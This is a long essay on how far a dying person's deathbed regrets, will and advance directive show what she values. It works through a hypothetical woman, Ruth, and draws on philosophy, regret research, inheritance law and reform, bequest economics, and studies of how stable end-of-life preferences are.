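Even a perfect survey of regrets wouldn't show that the dying are right. In *Jerks, Zombie Robots, and Other Philosophical Misadventures*, Schwitzgebel says he looked for research on what the dying regret, and the closest article he found was about elderly East Germans, who most regretted having been victims of war. He grants for the sake of argument that grandparents everywhere die wishing they had pursued their dreams and worried less about money, but he gives two reasons to doubt their judgment.

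Schwitzgebel first argues that the dying don't have to live by their own advice. If a 40-year-old says that money doesn't matter, her friends can ask why she hasn't quit her job, and the thought of quitting may remind her of the risks. A dying man can compare the life he had with an imagined one in which the dream worked out and the mortgage still got paid. Schwitzgebel compares this with wishing you had seized every day last week with more energy, which would have been better, but you forget how tired you were.

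A dying man who wishes he had chosen a different career has evidence about only one of the lives he is comparing. He knows what harm his career did to his family, but not what harm the alternative would have done. He may have less motive to deceive himself than a 40-year-old banker, who would have to change her life or feel foolish if she decided that banking wasn't worthwhile. That gives his judgment some weight, since we prefer judges who have no stake in a case, but a judge also hears evidence from both sides.

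The second reason is hindsight bias, the tendency to see what happened as having been obvious all along. It makes precautions look wasteful. If Ruth saved for a nursing home and never needed one, she may now think she should have spent the money on visits to her brother. But at 60 she couldn't have known she wouldn't need it. Hindsight bias also makes effort look unnecessary. A woman who built a successful business to prove she could may feel that she was always going to succeed and needn't have worked so hard.

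The objection about hindsight works best against regrets that depend on a forecast. Ruth is probably being unfair to herself if she says she should have known she would be fine without the savings. But if she regrets letting her brother think she didn't love him, when she did, her regret doesn't depend on a forecast that hindsight could distort.

A reader of an early version of Schwitzgebel's essay offered a more dismissive explanation: the rest of us attribute our own fantasies to the dying. On this view, the regrets are banal, nobody gathered them systematically, and plenty of people who dream of giving up work find that they value it. That would explain why Ware's list spread, but not why it seems to carry more authority than the same advice from someone who isn't dying. For it to have that authority, most of its readers must already believe that the dying know something others don't.

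Elsewhere in the book, Schwitzgebel discusses an idea from the philosopher Victoria McGeer that raises a further problem. McGeer argued that what people say about their attitudes tends to be true mainly because they live accordingly after saying it. Schwitzgebel's example is a man who announces in a bar that he loves Cole Porter, mostly to keep up with the conversation, and then becomes a fan. If Ruth had declared at 50 that her brother mattered more than her job, she would have had years to make that true or show that it wasn't, but she says it at 78, with perhaps a few weeks left.

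Schwitzgebel says he prefers the wisdom of 40-year-olds, who look back and ahead equally. But they have blind spots too, and may not yet know how a neglected friendship turns out. Ruth's family would do best with statements from both middle age and the end of her life. If she wrote at 45 that she was neglecting her brother and hated it, her deathbed regret would be much more convincing.

### Whether a regret shows that the choice was wrong

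Ruth may sincerely regret her working life without having chosen badly. McQueen (2017), in *When should we regret?*, argues that people should reject a regret if their decision was justified by the reasons available to them and the values they held at the time. His main example is Kim, a 48-year-old investment banker who has lost interest in finance and wishes she had become an environmental activist. She enjoyed economics when she was young and found banking worthwhile for years. McQueen thinks she has good reason to change jobs now but none to reproach her younger self. He contrasts her with Joe, who wanted to study music but chose physics to please his parents. Joe's regret is appropriate because he knew at the time that he was going against his own preferences.

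To apply this to Ruth, her family would have to know what she wanted when she was working late. She resembles Kim if she loved the work and knew what she was missing, and Joe if she sat at her desk wishing she were with her brother. Her family can't tell which from what she said in the hospital, and her words may even mislead them. McQueen warns that someone who accepts a regret like Kim's may come to believe that she never enjoyed her old life. An old letter or a colleague's memory would be better evidence.

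Many people seem to make McQueen's distinction without any theory. In *Unfinished Business and Experiences of Bereaved Families of Patients with Cancer*, a 2026 survey, 87.8 percent of respondents agreed that they had some regrets but, when they asked themselves what more they could have done, thought they had been doing their best.

Some philosophers think McQueen lets people off too easily. Bernard Williams held that a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own should still feel regret, and that we would have doubts about a driver who didn't. McQueen replies that the driver can be horrified by the death without reproaching himself. This dispute matters less to Ruth's family, because they want to know what she values. Her regret could be unfair to the woman she was at 40 and still be good evidence that she now cares about her brother.

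The absence of regret is just as hard to interpret. In *Making Peace with Moral Imperfection*, Golub (2019) imagines an actor, Greta, who took a job with a director she knew had been accused of sexual misconduct. She believes this was wrong and wouldn't do it again, yet she doesn't wish she had never worked with him. Golub argues that this can be rational because Greta may be attached to particular relationships and projects that her mistake made possible, and to the life story that made her who she is. She can't yet be attached in this way to anything a future mistake might bring.

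So if Ruth said she wouldn't change a thing, her family shouldn't conclude that she approved of every choice. She might have said it because she met her closest friend at the office. They would learn more by asking whether she would advise a niece in the same position to work the same hours.

### Regret over time

Psychologists have mostly studied regret in people who aren't dying. Gilovich and Medvec (1994) used surveys, interviews and experiments with imagined scenarios in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*. They concluded that actions cause more pain in the short term, but that people regret inactions more in the long run. In the best-known result, 84 percent of participants who looked back over their whole lives regretted a failure to act more than an action. Silicon Canals notes that only 32 people took part in that study.

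Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the original studies in 2022 with 988 Americans recruited online. Three supported the pattern, though with weaker effects. In the fourth, which asked people about their own recent and lifetime regrets, the balance between actions and inactions barely changed with time. This failure to replicate matters most here because a patient looking back on her life is much more like someone recalling their own regrets than someone judging a character in a scenario.

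If the pattern is real, it is another reason for caution about Ware's list. Gilovich and Shai Davidai later distinguished regret over failing to do what one ought to have done from regret over failing to become the person one hoped to be. According to Blog Herald, Gilovich finds that regrets of the second kind tend to be vaguer and harder to resolve than those of the first. Ware's top regret, about not having lived a life true to oneself, is of the second kind. It may be common near death because it lasts, and not because it involves the worst mistakes. If Ruth missed her brother's wedding for a meeting, then apologized and was forgiven, she might never mention it in the hospital, even though it may have been the worst thing she ever did to him.

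Psychologists have also disagreed about how much these lingering regrets hurt. Daniel Kahneman thought long-term regrets about inaction were largely wistful and not very troubling. He tested this with the original researchers, Gilovich and Medvec, and *Varieties of regret* reports considerable common ground, including that regretted actions bring mainly "hot" emotions such as anger. A man who regrets never learning the piano may be only wistful, and might not give up a single evening to practice even if he could have his time again.

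Other findings suggest that regret is not strongest on the deathbed. According to Silicon Canals, Neal Roese and Amy Summerville pooled eleven studies in 2005 and found that people's biggest regrets concerned education, followed by career, romance and parenting. They proposed that people regret most where they see the most opportunity to change things. The career category doesn't support the case against overwork, because it combines people who wished they had worked less with people who wished they had tried harder.

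### A short future or a clearer view

A theory by the psychologist Laura Carstensen explains many deathbed priorities without assuming that the dying have special insight. She argues that people's goals depend on how much time they think they have left. People who expect to live for decades have reason to learn skills, meet strangers and put up with dull work that may be useful later. When time is short, people turn to those they already love and to what feels meaningful now. A young person with a fatal illness should change in the same way, because the theory is about time remaining rather than age.

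On this account, Ruth could have been right to spend a Saturday at work at 40 and also be right to want her brother beside her at 78. An hour at the office used to bring her a salary, skills and a better job the next year, and now it would bring her nothing.

This affects how much Ruth's family can learn from her regret. Her family might start out thinking she was equally likely to have chosen well or badly, by her own standards at the time. If 80 percent of people who chose badly express this regret when dying, but so do 60 percent of those who chose well, hearing it from her raises the probability that she chose badly only from 50 to 57 percent. If only 10 percent of those who chose well express it, the probability rises to 89 percent. These figures are invented, and no one has measured the real ones. But if having little time left gives almost everyone the same priorities, the first case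 is closer to the truth.

Some deathbed changes may still come from new insight. Ruth might realize that she had stayed late at work for years because she was afraid of a quarrel with her brother, and that would be true however long she had to live. Her family could ask what she would do if the doctors were wrong and she had ten more years. If she says she would move closer to him, her preference doesn't depend on dying, but it may if she says she would probably go back to work.

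### Illness, medication and the people in the room

What a dying person wants can change within days. Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, asked 107 hospital patients in Portugal and Spain to rate their will to live from 0 to 10 once a day for 30 days. Most had cancer. The researchers fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings and found these patterns:

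| Will to live over the month | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Steadily high | 54% |
| Steadily moderate | 17% |
| Steadily low | 4% |
| Weakening | 22% |
| Strengthening | 3% |

Three quarters of the patients were therefore fairly stable by this measure. But because the measure is a straight line, a patient who swung between 2 and 8 all month could also count as stable. The study also excluded anyone with dementia or delirium, and patients needed a prognosis of at least three months when they joined. An earlier study of terminally ill patients by Tataryn and Harvey Chochinov, which Julião and colleagues summarize, found that the will to live varies greatly and that the swings grow as death approaches.

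Patients who rated their will to live lower tended to have worse symptoms overall (a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the link was about equally strong for physical symptoms and for depression and anxiety. *To Live or Die* found that among people aged 100 or more, half of those unwilling to live longer were often or always in pain, compared with 23 percent of those who wanted to live longer. A wish to die can be sincere even when someone is in pain or depressed, but doctors should treat both before they take the wish as settled, and then ask again.

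Delirium, a sudden confusion that often comes and goes, is common in the last days of life. A delirious patient may make a request she would disown an hour later, so it matters what time of day she spoke and whether she could follow the conversation. Opioids can also cause drowsiness and confusion. One of Hanson's readers suggested, without offering evidence, that they produce the typical deathbed regrets, but a patient whose pain is controlled may think more clearly than one in agony.

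The people at the bedside also affect what a patient says. In the 2026 survey of bereaved families, half agreed they had avoided talking about death with the patient and wished they had been franker. One widow in *Meaning-making in home-based end-of-life care* thought her husband may have had more wishes near the end, but that she had never created an atmosphere in which he could voice them. Ruth's silence on a subject may mean only that someone in the room didn't want to hear about it. If her nephew hopes to inherit the house, a wish she expresses only in front of him deserves less trust.

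A structured interview can reduce some of these problems. Chochinov, a Canadian psychiatrist, developed dignity therapy, in which a therapist asks a dying patient prepared questions, such as what they are proudest of and what they want to tell the people they love. The therapist records the conversation, edits the transcript and goes over it with the patient, who can correct it and leave it to their family. The resulting document is similar to a legacy letter, but patients can produce it even if they are too weak to write.

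The chance to make corrections is valuable because the patient endorses the words twice. However, she knows that her family will read them, and her answers will differ depending on whether she is asked about pride or shame. Clinicians also use such interviews to comfort patients, so researchers test whether they do. A 2025 trial of a related method, *The effects of narrative care combined with life review on psychological distress*, used questionnaires on meaning in life and quality of life. Those can show whether the interviews helped patients, but not whether the patients described their values accurately.

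### Which deathbed statements deserve weight

If Ruth, who is dying, asks her family to bring her brother to the hospital, they should have little doubt that she wants to see him. She knows what she is asking for and will experience the result herself. Having little time left is no reason to discount her request, because the visit would happen before she dies. If she asks a nurse on Tuesday and her niece on Friday, and is lucid both times, the family can largely rule out a passing mood or pressure from one visitor. The same is true of requests about pain relief, a priest or the music at her funeral, except that she won't experience the funeral.

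A wish that someone repeats is better evidence of what they want than the last wish they express. People treasure last words partly because they think of a life as a story, in which the ending changes the meaning of what came before. Schwitzgebel gives this idea some credit, but notes that an author chooses a last sentence for its significance, whereas a dying thought may come from panic at a lack of air. If Ruth asks for her brother all week but sends him away in her final, confused hour, her family should believe that she wanted him there.

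Her general regret about work deserves less weight. It supports other evidence that she loves her brother, but it is weak evidence that she chose badly at 40 and even weaker evidence that her niece should turn down a promotion.

Her request that no one ever sell the house is harder to judge. It is specific and concerns something her family can still decide, and she may repeat it every day. But it covers decades she won't see, and other people will pay for the repairs. Schwitzgebel's point about the consequences of advice applies more here than to her regrets. Her family can believe she means it and still not know what she would want if keeping the house ruined her niece. Whether a promise to keep it would bind them is a separate question. While she is lucid, they should ask why the house matters to her. She may want it to stay in the family whatever happens, or she may only worry that her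 brother, who lives in the back bedroom, will have nowhere to go.

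## What wills show about a person's values

While Ruth is lucid, her family can ask her what she meant about the house. After she dies, they will have her will, and nobody can explain its largest gift, which goes to a river charity. To make wills more trustworthy, courts ask whether the testator could think clearly, reject most documents that she did not sign in front of witnesses, and strike out gifts that someone forced her to make. These safeguards settle some doubts about the gift, but they don't show whether Ruth cared about the charity, which is what bothers her family most.

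### Whether the testator could think clearly

John Banks spent time in a county asylum in 1841. For years afterwards he believed that evil spirits and a dead man named Featherstone Alexander were chasing him. In 1863 he made a will leaving his property to his niece, Margaret Goodfellow, who lived with him. She died two years after he did, and the property was due to pass to her heir, who was not a blood relation of Banks. Banks's heir challenged the will.

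In the Queen's Bench's *Banks v Goodfellow*, decided in 1870, the judges upheld it and set out the test that English courts still use when they assess a will after a death. The testator must be able to understand:

- that she is making a will, and what it will do
- roughly what she owns
- who has a claim on her, such as her children.

A disorder of the mind also must not "poison" the testator's affections, and a delusion must not lead her to leave her property in a way she otherwise wouldn't have. Banks met this test because his delusions had nothing to do with his niece. He was also careful with money. When his agent offered him a cheque for part of the rent the agent had collected, Banks pointed out that a cheque was no use to him with no bank nearby.

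The test is what the testator is able to consider, and she may consider it and still make an unfair will. The judges relied on an earlier case about a man who, on his deathbed, left everything to his second wife. He had to be capable of remembering his other relatives, understanding their claims and deliberately leaving them out. If he was, the injustice to them would not invalidate the will. That court was especially worried about a testator so weak that one person at the bedside could take up his whole attention. Ruth likewise had to be able to consider her brother when she made her will, but she didn't have to leave him anything.

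The Queen's Bench also reasoned that the law gives testators so much freedom because people's affections and good sense would, on the whole, divide property better than a fixed rule could. The judges quoted with approval an American judge who held that someone too feeble to negotiate a contract may still be fit to make a will, because most people have thought about their wills at various times in their lives. If so, nearly every will would express a considered preference, but neither court offered evidence for this claim, and later research on how people make wills suggests that many give some of the contents very little thought.

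### Signatures and witnesses

In 1941 the American legal scholars Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson identified three purposes behind the formal requirements for a will. The evidentiary purpose is to give the court a lasting and reliable record of what the testator wanted. The ritual purpose is to make her realize she is doing something serious, and the protective purpose is to guard her against fraud and pressure. *The four functions of will formalities*, on willstrustsestates.info, traces a fourth purpose to Lon Fuller, who wrote about contracts the same year. He called it channeling. If everyone uses the same form, courts seldom have to work out whether a document is a will.

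Only the ritual purpose has much to do with whether a testator thought hard, and the ritual can be perfunctory. *Wills Formalities in the Twenty-First Century* (Crawford, 2019) retells the case of Charles Groffman, who asked two guests to witness his signed will during an evening at home with friends. One went with him to the dining room, signed, and returned to the lounge before the other came in and signed. The judge refused the will because the two witnesses had not been in the room together, although he was satisfied that it expressed what Groffman wanted. The court would have accepted the same document, with no more thought behind it, if the second guest had come in a few minutes earlier.

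Crawford argues that the formalities have never served their stated purposes well, and that courts should ask only whether a document is authentic and the person intended it as her will. The evidence on witnesses supports her. The drafters of the Uniform Probate Code, a model law that at least eighteen American states have adopted in whole or in part, noted that people who pressure a testator usually get someone else to act as witness. Ruth's witnesses can probably confirm that she signed, but they are unlikely to know why she chose rivers.

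Many places now let courts excuse mistakes in how a will was made. In 1975 South Australia allowed them to accept a defective will if the dead person had intended it to be her will, and the Uniform Probate Code has a similar rule that requires clear and convincing evidence. A New Jersey court refused a signed and notarized will in 2003 because it had no witnesses, but Crawford notes that the state has since passed such a law. The law didn't help one New Jersey woman, who gave her attorney notes for a new will and died before she could read the draft. The courts refused both the notes and the draft. Nobody could show that she had meant the draft, which differed from her notes, to be final. Her family could still learn a good deal from the notes about what she wanted.

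### Pressure and deathbed gifts to charity

A will is also invalid if the testator made it under undue influence, which in English law means coercion, or pressure that overpowers her mind without convincing her. Persuasion is allowed. A nephew who visits Ruth every week and tells her how much he loves the house has done nothing unlawful, even if she changes her will as a result. But her family would learn less about her values from the new will than if the change had been her own idea.

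Coercion is also hard to prove, since it usually happens in private and the testator, who would be the best witness, has died by the time anyone challenges the will. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) concludes that English courts make proving it too difficult. The lack of a successful challenge is therefore only weak evidence that the testator was free of pressure.

Lawmakers once treated any charitable gift made near death as suspect. In the Mortmain Act of 1736, Parliament complained of land given to charity by "languishing or dying persons" at the expense of their heirs. The act required donors to hand over land by deed at least twelve months before they died, so in practice nobody could leave land to a charity by will. Some American states later passed milder laws. Pennsylvania voided charitable gifts in wills made within thirty days of death, and Florida let close relatives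 contest those made within six months. State supreme courts struck down the Pennsylvania law in 1974 and the Florida one in 1990.

The legislators who passed these laws feared that the approach of death made people easy to exploit, particularly by clergy who could offer help with the next life. Bronnie Ware's readers assume the opposite, that it clears people's minds. The legislators' fear was reasonable, but a deadline is a crude way to act on it, and a court can learn more by asking who was in the room when the will was signed. Under the Pennsylvania rule, a healthy woman's gift to charity failed if she died in a car crash three weeks after signing her will, while a gift that a priest had bullied out of a man on his deathbed stood if the man lingered for five weeks.

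### The proposed reforms in England and Wales

The Law Commission published its proposals in May 2025, along with a draft bill to replace the Wills Act 1837. These are the main ones:

| Subject | Present law | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in form | The will fails, however clear the intention | Courts could accept a document or recording that shows clear and genuine intentions, if these were unchanged at death |
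| Undue influence | The challenger must prove coercion | Where there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, courts could infer coercion, and anyone defending the will would have to disprove it |
| Mental capacity | *Banks v Goodfellow* after a death; the Mental Capacity Act 2005 when a court is deciding whether to make a will for a living person | The 2005 Act in both situations |
| Marriage or civil partnership | Cancels an existing will | Would no longer do so |
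| Minimum age | 18 | 16, or younger with a court's permission |
| Electronic wills | Validity unclear | Valid if they meet an extra requirement for security |

The first proposal would make some informal wills better evidence of what a person wanted than formal ones. Before excusing a mistake, a court would have to be satisfied that the document still matched the person's settled wishes when she died. No court asks that about a properly signed will, which is why June Fairbrother's house went to the animal charities under a will she had spent her last months trying to replace.

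The Law Commission expects the 1870 and modern capacity tests to differ only at the margins, and gives the example of an illness that alters someone's feelings and values. A testator with such an illness might fail the 1870 test but pass the modern one. Her will would be valid, but her family couldn't assume it reflected what she had cared about for most of her life.

Allowing electronic wills would not make a late-night message a will. Patterson (2026), in *Electronic Wills after Modernising Wills Law*, points out that the proposed standard excludes typed names and pasted images of signatures, and that no tool in ordinary household use meets it.

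None of this was law by late November 2026, so if Ruth lives in England, her will still has to satisfy the Act of 1837. The government welcomed the report on the day it came out, and a full response was due within a year, according to The Gazette's *The Law Commission publishes recommendations to reform the law of wills*. When an MP asked about the response in June 2026, the justice minister Sarah Sackman promised one "in due course", according to Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026). A House of Lords committee then complained that nothing was happening. Sackman replied that officials were working on the proposals and would publish the response "as soon as possible", as Rose (2026) reports in *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*.

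### What a bequest costs

Even a perfectly executed will does not settle what its contents show about the testator. Ruth gives up less by leaving money to the river charity in her will than she would have by donating it during her lifetime, because she won't have to live without it.

The bequest is still evidence of what Ruth values. A remark to a visitor commits her to nothing, but her executor will send the money. Most wills are also private until the testator dies, so she gets little admiration for her generosity. Every pound she leaves to the charity is one her brother and niece don't get. The will therefore shows how she ranks rivers against her family's comfort, whereas a lifetime donation would have shown how she ranked them against her own. If she is fond of her niece, the will may be the harder test of how much she cares about rivers.

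The way a person divides an estate shows much more about their values than its size does. Ruth's remaining savings may be money she set aside in case she needed nursing care, and she may never have meant to leave so much to anyone.

### Why people leave money as they do

Economists have offered several explanations for bequests, and each implies something different about the testator's values. On the altruistic account, parents care how their children fare, so we would expect them to leave more to a child who is poor or ill. On the strategic account, parents use the prospect of an inheritance to get attention while they are alive. People may also follow custom, which in many families means equal shares.

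Judges described the strategic account before economists tested it. The court in *Banks v Goodfellow* quoted the American judge James Kent, who observed that very old people are apt to be left alone, and that control over property is one of the best means they have of commanding attention. In *The Strategic Bequest Motive* (1985), Douglas Bernheim, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers tested the idea on survey data about older Americans. In families with at least two children, the children visited and telephoned more when their parents had more wealth to leave in a will. The researchers found no such pattern in families with one child, which fits the theory, because the parent of an only child can't threaten to leave the money to another child.

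If parents used their wills this way, or to help the neediest child, we would expect many unequal wills, but most are equal. In a 1996 paper, the economist Mark Wilhelm matched American estate tax records with the heirs' own tax returns and found that more than two thirds of parents had given their children exactly equal shares. He found little sign that poorer children got more.

This counts against both theories in their simple forms, though both can be defended. A threat to disinherit someone can work without being carried out, so a strategic parent whose children all visit may divide everything equally. An altruistic parent may have helped the struggling child years earlier, and other studies of American families do find that living parents give more to their poorer children. Bernheim and Sergei Severinov later suggested another reason for equal shares, that children take a will as a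 sign of how much their parents loved them. A mother who worries more about one son may still leave equal shares so that the other doesn't think she loved him less.

An equal will is poor evidence of how a parent felt about each child, since custom and tact would produce the same document. An unequal will usually has a more specific cause. Marco Francesconi, Robert Pollak and Domenico Tabasso found in *Unequal Bequests* that about a third of older American parents with wills planned to divide their estates unequally. Such plans were concentrated in families with stepchildren or with children the parent no longer saw.

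Ruth's will also departs from custom, since people in her position usually leave most of their money to relatives. The judges in 1870 thought that if a testator suffered from delusions, a departure like this was a reason to doubt the testator's fitness to make a will. But nobody doubts Ruth's mind, so the departure makes her will more informative, because she can't have left her money to a river charity merely to follow custom.

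### Whether anyone asked

But she may have done it because somebody suggested it. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that applies psychology to public policy, ran a trial with a legal firm that wrote wills for people over the telephone. Some of the firm's will-writers didn't mention charity. Others asked callers whether they would like to leave money to charity. The rest said that many customers liked to do so and asked whether the caller was passionate about any causes.

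| What the will-writer said | Callers who left a gift to charity |
|---|---|
| Nothing about charity | About 5% |
| Plain question | About 10% |
| Stronger question | About 15% |

One sentence from a stranger tripled the number of donors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people think about their wills for years. If the questions deterred nobody who would have given anyway, only about a third of the donors who heard the stronger question, and about half of those who heard the plain one, would have left a gift unprompted.

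The trial can't show whether the other donors really cared about charity. Some callers may have supported a charity for years without realizing they could put it in a will, in which case the question reminded them of a value they already held. Others may have felt awkward about saying no, especially after hearing that many customers said yes. A follow-up call a year later, asking donors whether they still wanted the gift, would have helped separate the two groups.

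Typical gifts in the trial were a few thousand pounds. Someone might agree to that on the telephone out of politeness, but politeness is less likely to explain why Ruth left most of her money to charity. Neither question in the trial mentioned a particular cause. A solicitor's question might explain why Ruth gave to charity at all, but if she suggested rivers herself, her choice of rivers over hospitals or donkeys is still evidence about her values.

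### Old wills and late changes

Testators also change their minds about charity. Russell James, who studies charitable giving, tracked older Americans' estate plans through the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews the same people every two years. He found that they often added or dropped charities, and that many of these changes came in the last few years before death.

The date Ruth signed her will therefore matters. If she made it at 55 and never changed it, it shows what she wanted at 55. She may have kept it because she still agreed with it, or because she never got round to seeing a solicitor. If she reread it at 75, changed her executor and kept the charity, she has in effect chosen the charity twice. A gift she first added last month is the most up to date, but it needs a closer look, since illness or a persuasive visitor could also explain it. If, as James's findings suggest,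 ordinary donors often change their plans late in life, a late change is not in itself a sign that something went wrong.

### People who leave no will

The Law Commission has estimated that 40 percent of adults have no will. If they die without one, fixed rules decide who inherits, and Citizens Advice's *Making a will* warns that the result may not be what they would have wanted. A person may have left no will because they didn't know the rules, disliked thinking about death, put the job off, or assumed that they owned too little to bother. Relatives may therefore be wrong when they say, as they sometimes do, that the person knew the rules and must have been content with them.

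Some people don't know that they have no will. Marriage cancels an existing will in England and Wales, and people consulted by the Law Commission said that most of the public don't know this. A widower who leaves everything to his children and then remarries may die believing that they will inherit, when most or all of his estate will go to his new wife. Even if he finds out, he may be unable to make a new will, because that requires more mental capacity than marrying does. And a dying 17-year-old who wants to keep her money from a father who abandoned her can't make a valid will, so her lack of one doesn't show what she wants.

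If Ruth had died without a will, spouse, children or living parents, her brother would have been among the first to inherit. Her family might have taken that as proof that she loved him after all, though it would have reflected only the inheritance rules for siblings.

Ruth's family has her will and perhaps her solicitor's file. Solicitors have good reason to take notes when they talk with elderly clients, in case someone later disputes the will. The notes may show who first mentioned charity, whether anyone else was in the room, and what Ruth said when the solicitor asked about her brother. If she arrived with the name of the river charity written on a piece of paper, her family can stop wondering whether somebody suggested it to her that afternoon.

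## Whether advance directives match what people later want

Unlike her will, Ruth's advance directive will apply while she is still alive, possibly years after she signed it. If she has changed her mind about feeding tubes by then, her doctors could withhold one that she would accept, and she would have no way to stop them. That risk depends on how often people change their minds about treatment near the end of life, and two large reviews appear to disagree about that.

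### What the reviews counted

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that followed people's preferences over time. Only 24 gave enough detail to calculate the share of preferences that stayed the same, and in 17 of those the share was above 70 percent. Preferences were more stable among people with more education and those who had done some advance care planning, which means discussing and recording wishes for future care. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, which is mildly reassuring about Ruth's refusal of the tube.

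*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. The review concludes that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when a decision is needed, instead of relying on wishes recorded in advance.

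The difference in patients can't explain why the later review found more change. Murali and colleagues included only seriously ill people, while the earlier review, by Auriemma and colleagues, also included older people without a serious illness. The earlier review found that seriously ill people had steadier preferences, so the later one should have found less change. The later review did include studies of where people wanted to die, while the earlier one excluded studies that covered only that question.

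The definitions of stability explain more of the difference. Auriemma and colleagues accepted either the share of people whose preferences were stable or the share of preferences that were stable. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any point, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. If Ruth answered ten questions about treatment on two occasions and changed one answer, 90 percent of her preferences would be stable, but Murali and colleagues would count her as unstable.

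Among the better studies in the 2025 review, the share of patients who had changed their preferences was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra interview. The length of the study made no detectable difference.

### Why more interviews find more change

If 10 percent of patients change their minds between one interview and the next, and each interval is independent of the others, a researcher who interviewed them twice would report that 90 percent were stable. Over seven interviews, and therefore six intervals, the share who never changed would fall to 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent.

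For a directive, though, it doesn't matter whether someone has ever wavered. A patient who changed her mind in March and changed it back in June still wants what she wrote. If there are only two options, and people are equally likely to switch in either direction, the figures look like this:

| Intervals since the first interview | Changed at least once | Latest answer differs from the first |
|---|---|---|
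| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% |
| 6 | 47% | 37% |

The last column is the better guide to how often a directive would be out of date, and studies that count any change overstate the problem. Even so, directives are wrong for more than a third of the people who write them, so it is not safe to follow them blindly.

Real patients can change their minds faster than this. Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore, reports that researchers interviewed 200 people with advanced heart failure every four months for two years. In that time, 64 percent switched at least once between wanting aggressive care and not wanting it. A switching rate of about 16 percent every four months would produce that total over two years. Patients switched in both directions, so many of them may have ended up with their original preference.

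The assumption of independence could be wrong. If a fifth of patients chose at random between two answers at every interview and the rest never changed theirs, 10 percent would still change each time, but only about 20 percent would have changed at least once after six intervals. Directives would then work well for most people and be useless for a minority. *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* (Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2019) provides a rough check. Its 104 patients were asked to choose between comfort and prolonging life, and were followed for up to three months. After one month, 81 percent gave the same answer as before. If independent changes had continued at that rate, about 65 percent would have kept the same answer throughout, allowing for how long each patient stayed in the study. The actual figure was 68 percent, so in this group,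 at least, the changes do not seem to have come mainly from a few patients who kept changing their minds.

### People who don't notice that they have changed

The most reassuring evidence comes from a Dutch study, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), which followed more than 5,700 people who already had advance directives. Most belonged to Right to Die-NL, an association that supplies forms for refusing treatment and requesting euthanasia. The others belonged to a Christian patients' association whose members sign a "wish-to-live statement" rejecting both futile treatment and any action to end life.

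The researchers sent questionnaires every 18 months from 2005 to 2011. From 2007 on, they asked people who had been through an illness, a bereavement or another major event whether it had changed their preferences about the end of life. Each time, about 97 or 98 percent said their preferences had stayed the same or grown stronger. Fewer than 2 percent said their preferences had changed, and the rest were unsure.

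These people were unusually committed, since only 7 percent of the Dutch population had a directive and they had also joined an association. Anyone who gave up their membership left the study, so the figures would exclude a member who turned against euthanasia and resigned. In the same 18-month periods, between 6 and 10 percent of Right to Die-NL members who had been through a major event altered their directive or wrote a new one. Some were probably only clarifying it, but this is several times the share who said their preferences had changed.

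A more serious weakness is that the researchers asked people whether their views had changed instead of comparing their answers over time, and people are bad at judging this. A team that included the psychologists Peter Ditto and Elizabeth Loftus asked 401 people over 65 which life-sustaining treatments they would want if they were seriously ill. A year later, the researchers asked them to recall their answers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills*, about a third had changed their minds, and most of those thought they hadn't. On the Dutch questionnaire, such people would have reported no change.

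A small Spanish study avoided this problem by asking people the same questions twice. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) reports that 86 percent of 85 older people had not changed their preferences after 18 months. That is lower than the Dutch figure but still high. With only two interviews, the researchers would have missed anyone who changed their mind and then changed it back. People who had developed new illnesses or lost a relative were more likely to have changed their preferences.

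People who don't notice that their views have changed won't think to update their directives. Ruth may leave hers in a drawer for ten years because she is sure that it says what she thinks. Her family would learn more by asking her about feeding tubes without showing her the form first. They can't judge from the form's age whether it still matches her wishes. *POLST recall, concordance, and decision quality outcomes among nursing home residents* (Hickman, Sudore and colleagues, 2023) examined POLST forms, which are medical orders based on a patient's wishes about life-sustaining treatment. Only half of the residents and surrogates remembered the form they had signed. Neither remembering it nor having signed it recently was a reliable sign that it matched what they now wanted.

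### Why people change their minds

Healthy people often misjudge what life with an illness or disability would be like. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, describe how people picture an event different from the one that occurs, dwell on what they would lose, and forget that they might find ways to cope. They quote the writer Wilfrid Sheed, who had polio and then cancer, on how people who are ill come to accept less: "you'd be amazed at how little you're willing to settle for". Murali and colleagues also point to projection bias, the tendency to assume that present preferences will last.

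Some refusals of treatment are much more likely than others to rest on a wrong prediction about how the person would feel. If Ruth refused a feeding tube because she dreads being disabled, she may be wrong about how she would feel after a stroke that left her unable to swallow but able to enjoy her brother's company. If she refused it in case she became permanently unconscious, there would be no experience for her to misjudge. So her family should have more confidence in a refusal that covers unconsciousness than in one that covers disability.

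Some sick people become more willing to accept treatment, as adaptation might lead us to expect, but others become less willing. *The Progression of End-of-Life Wishes and Concordance with End-of-Life Care* (2024) examined the records of 796 people who died in 2020 with a POLST form on file and found that their wishes moved toward less intensive treatment as death approached. The patients may have found the treatments worse than they expected, or realized that the treatments were unlikely to help.

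Patients' understanding of their prognosis and their mood also affect what they want. In one study in the 2025 review, people who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move toward aggressive care. Another linked hopelessness to a shift in priority from living longer to quality of life. *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions* describes an experiment in which researchers put people in a good or bad mood, asked them about treatments such as tube feeding during a coma, and repeated the exercise four weeks later. People in a bad mood at the second session changed more of their decisions. Bad moods were also associated with false memories of the earlier decisions.

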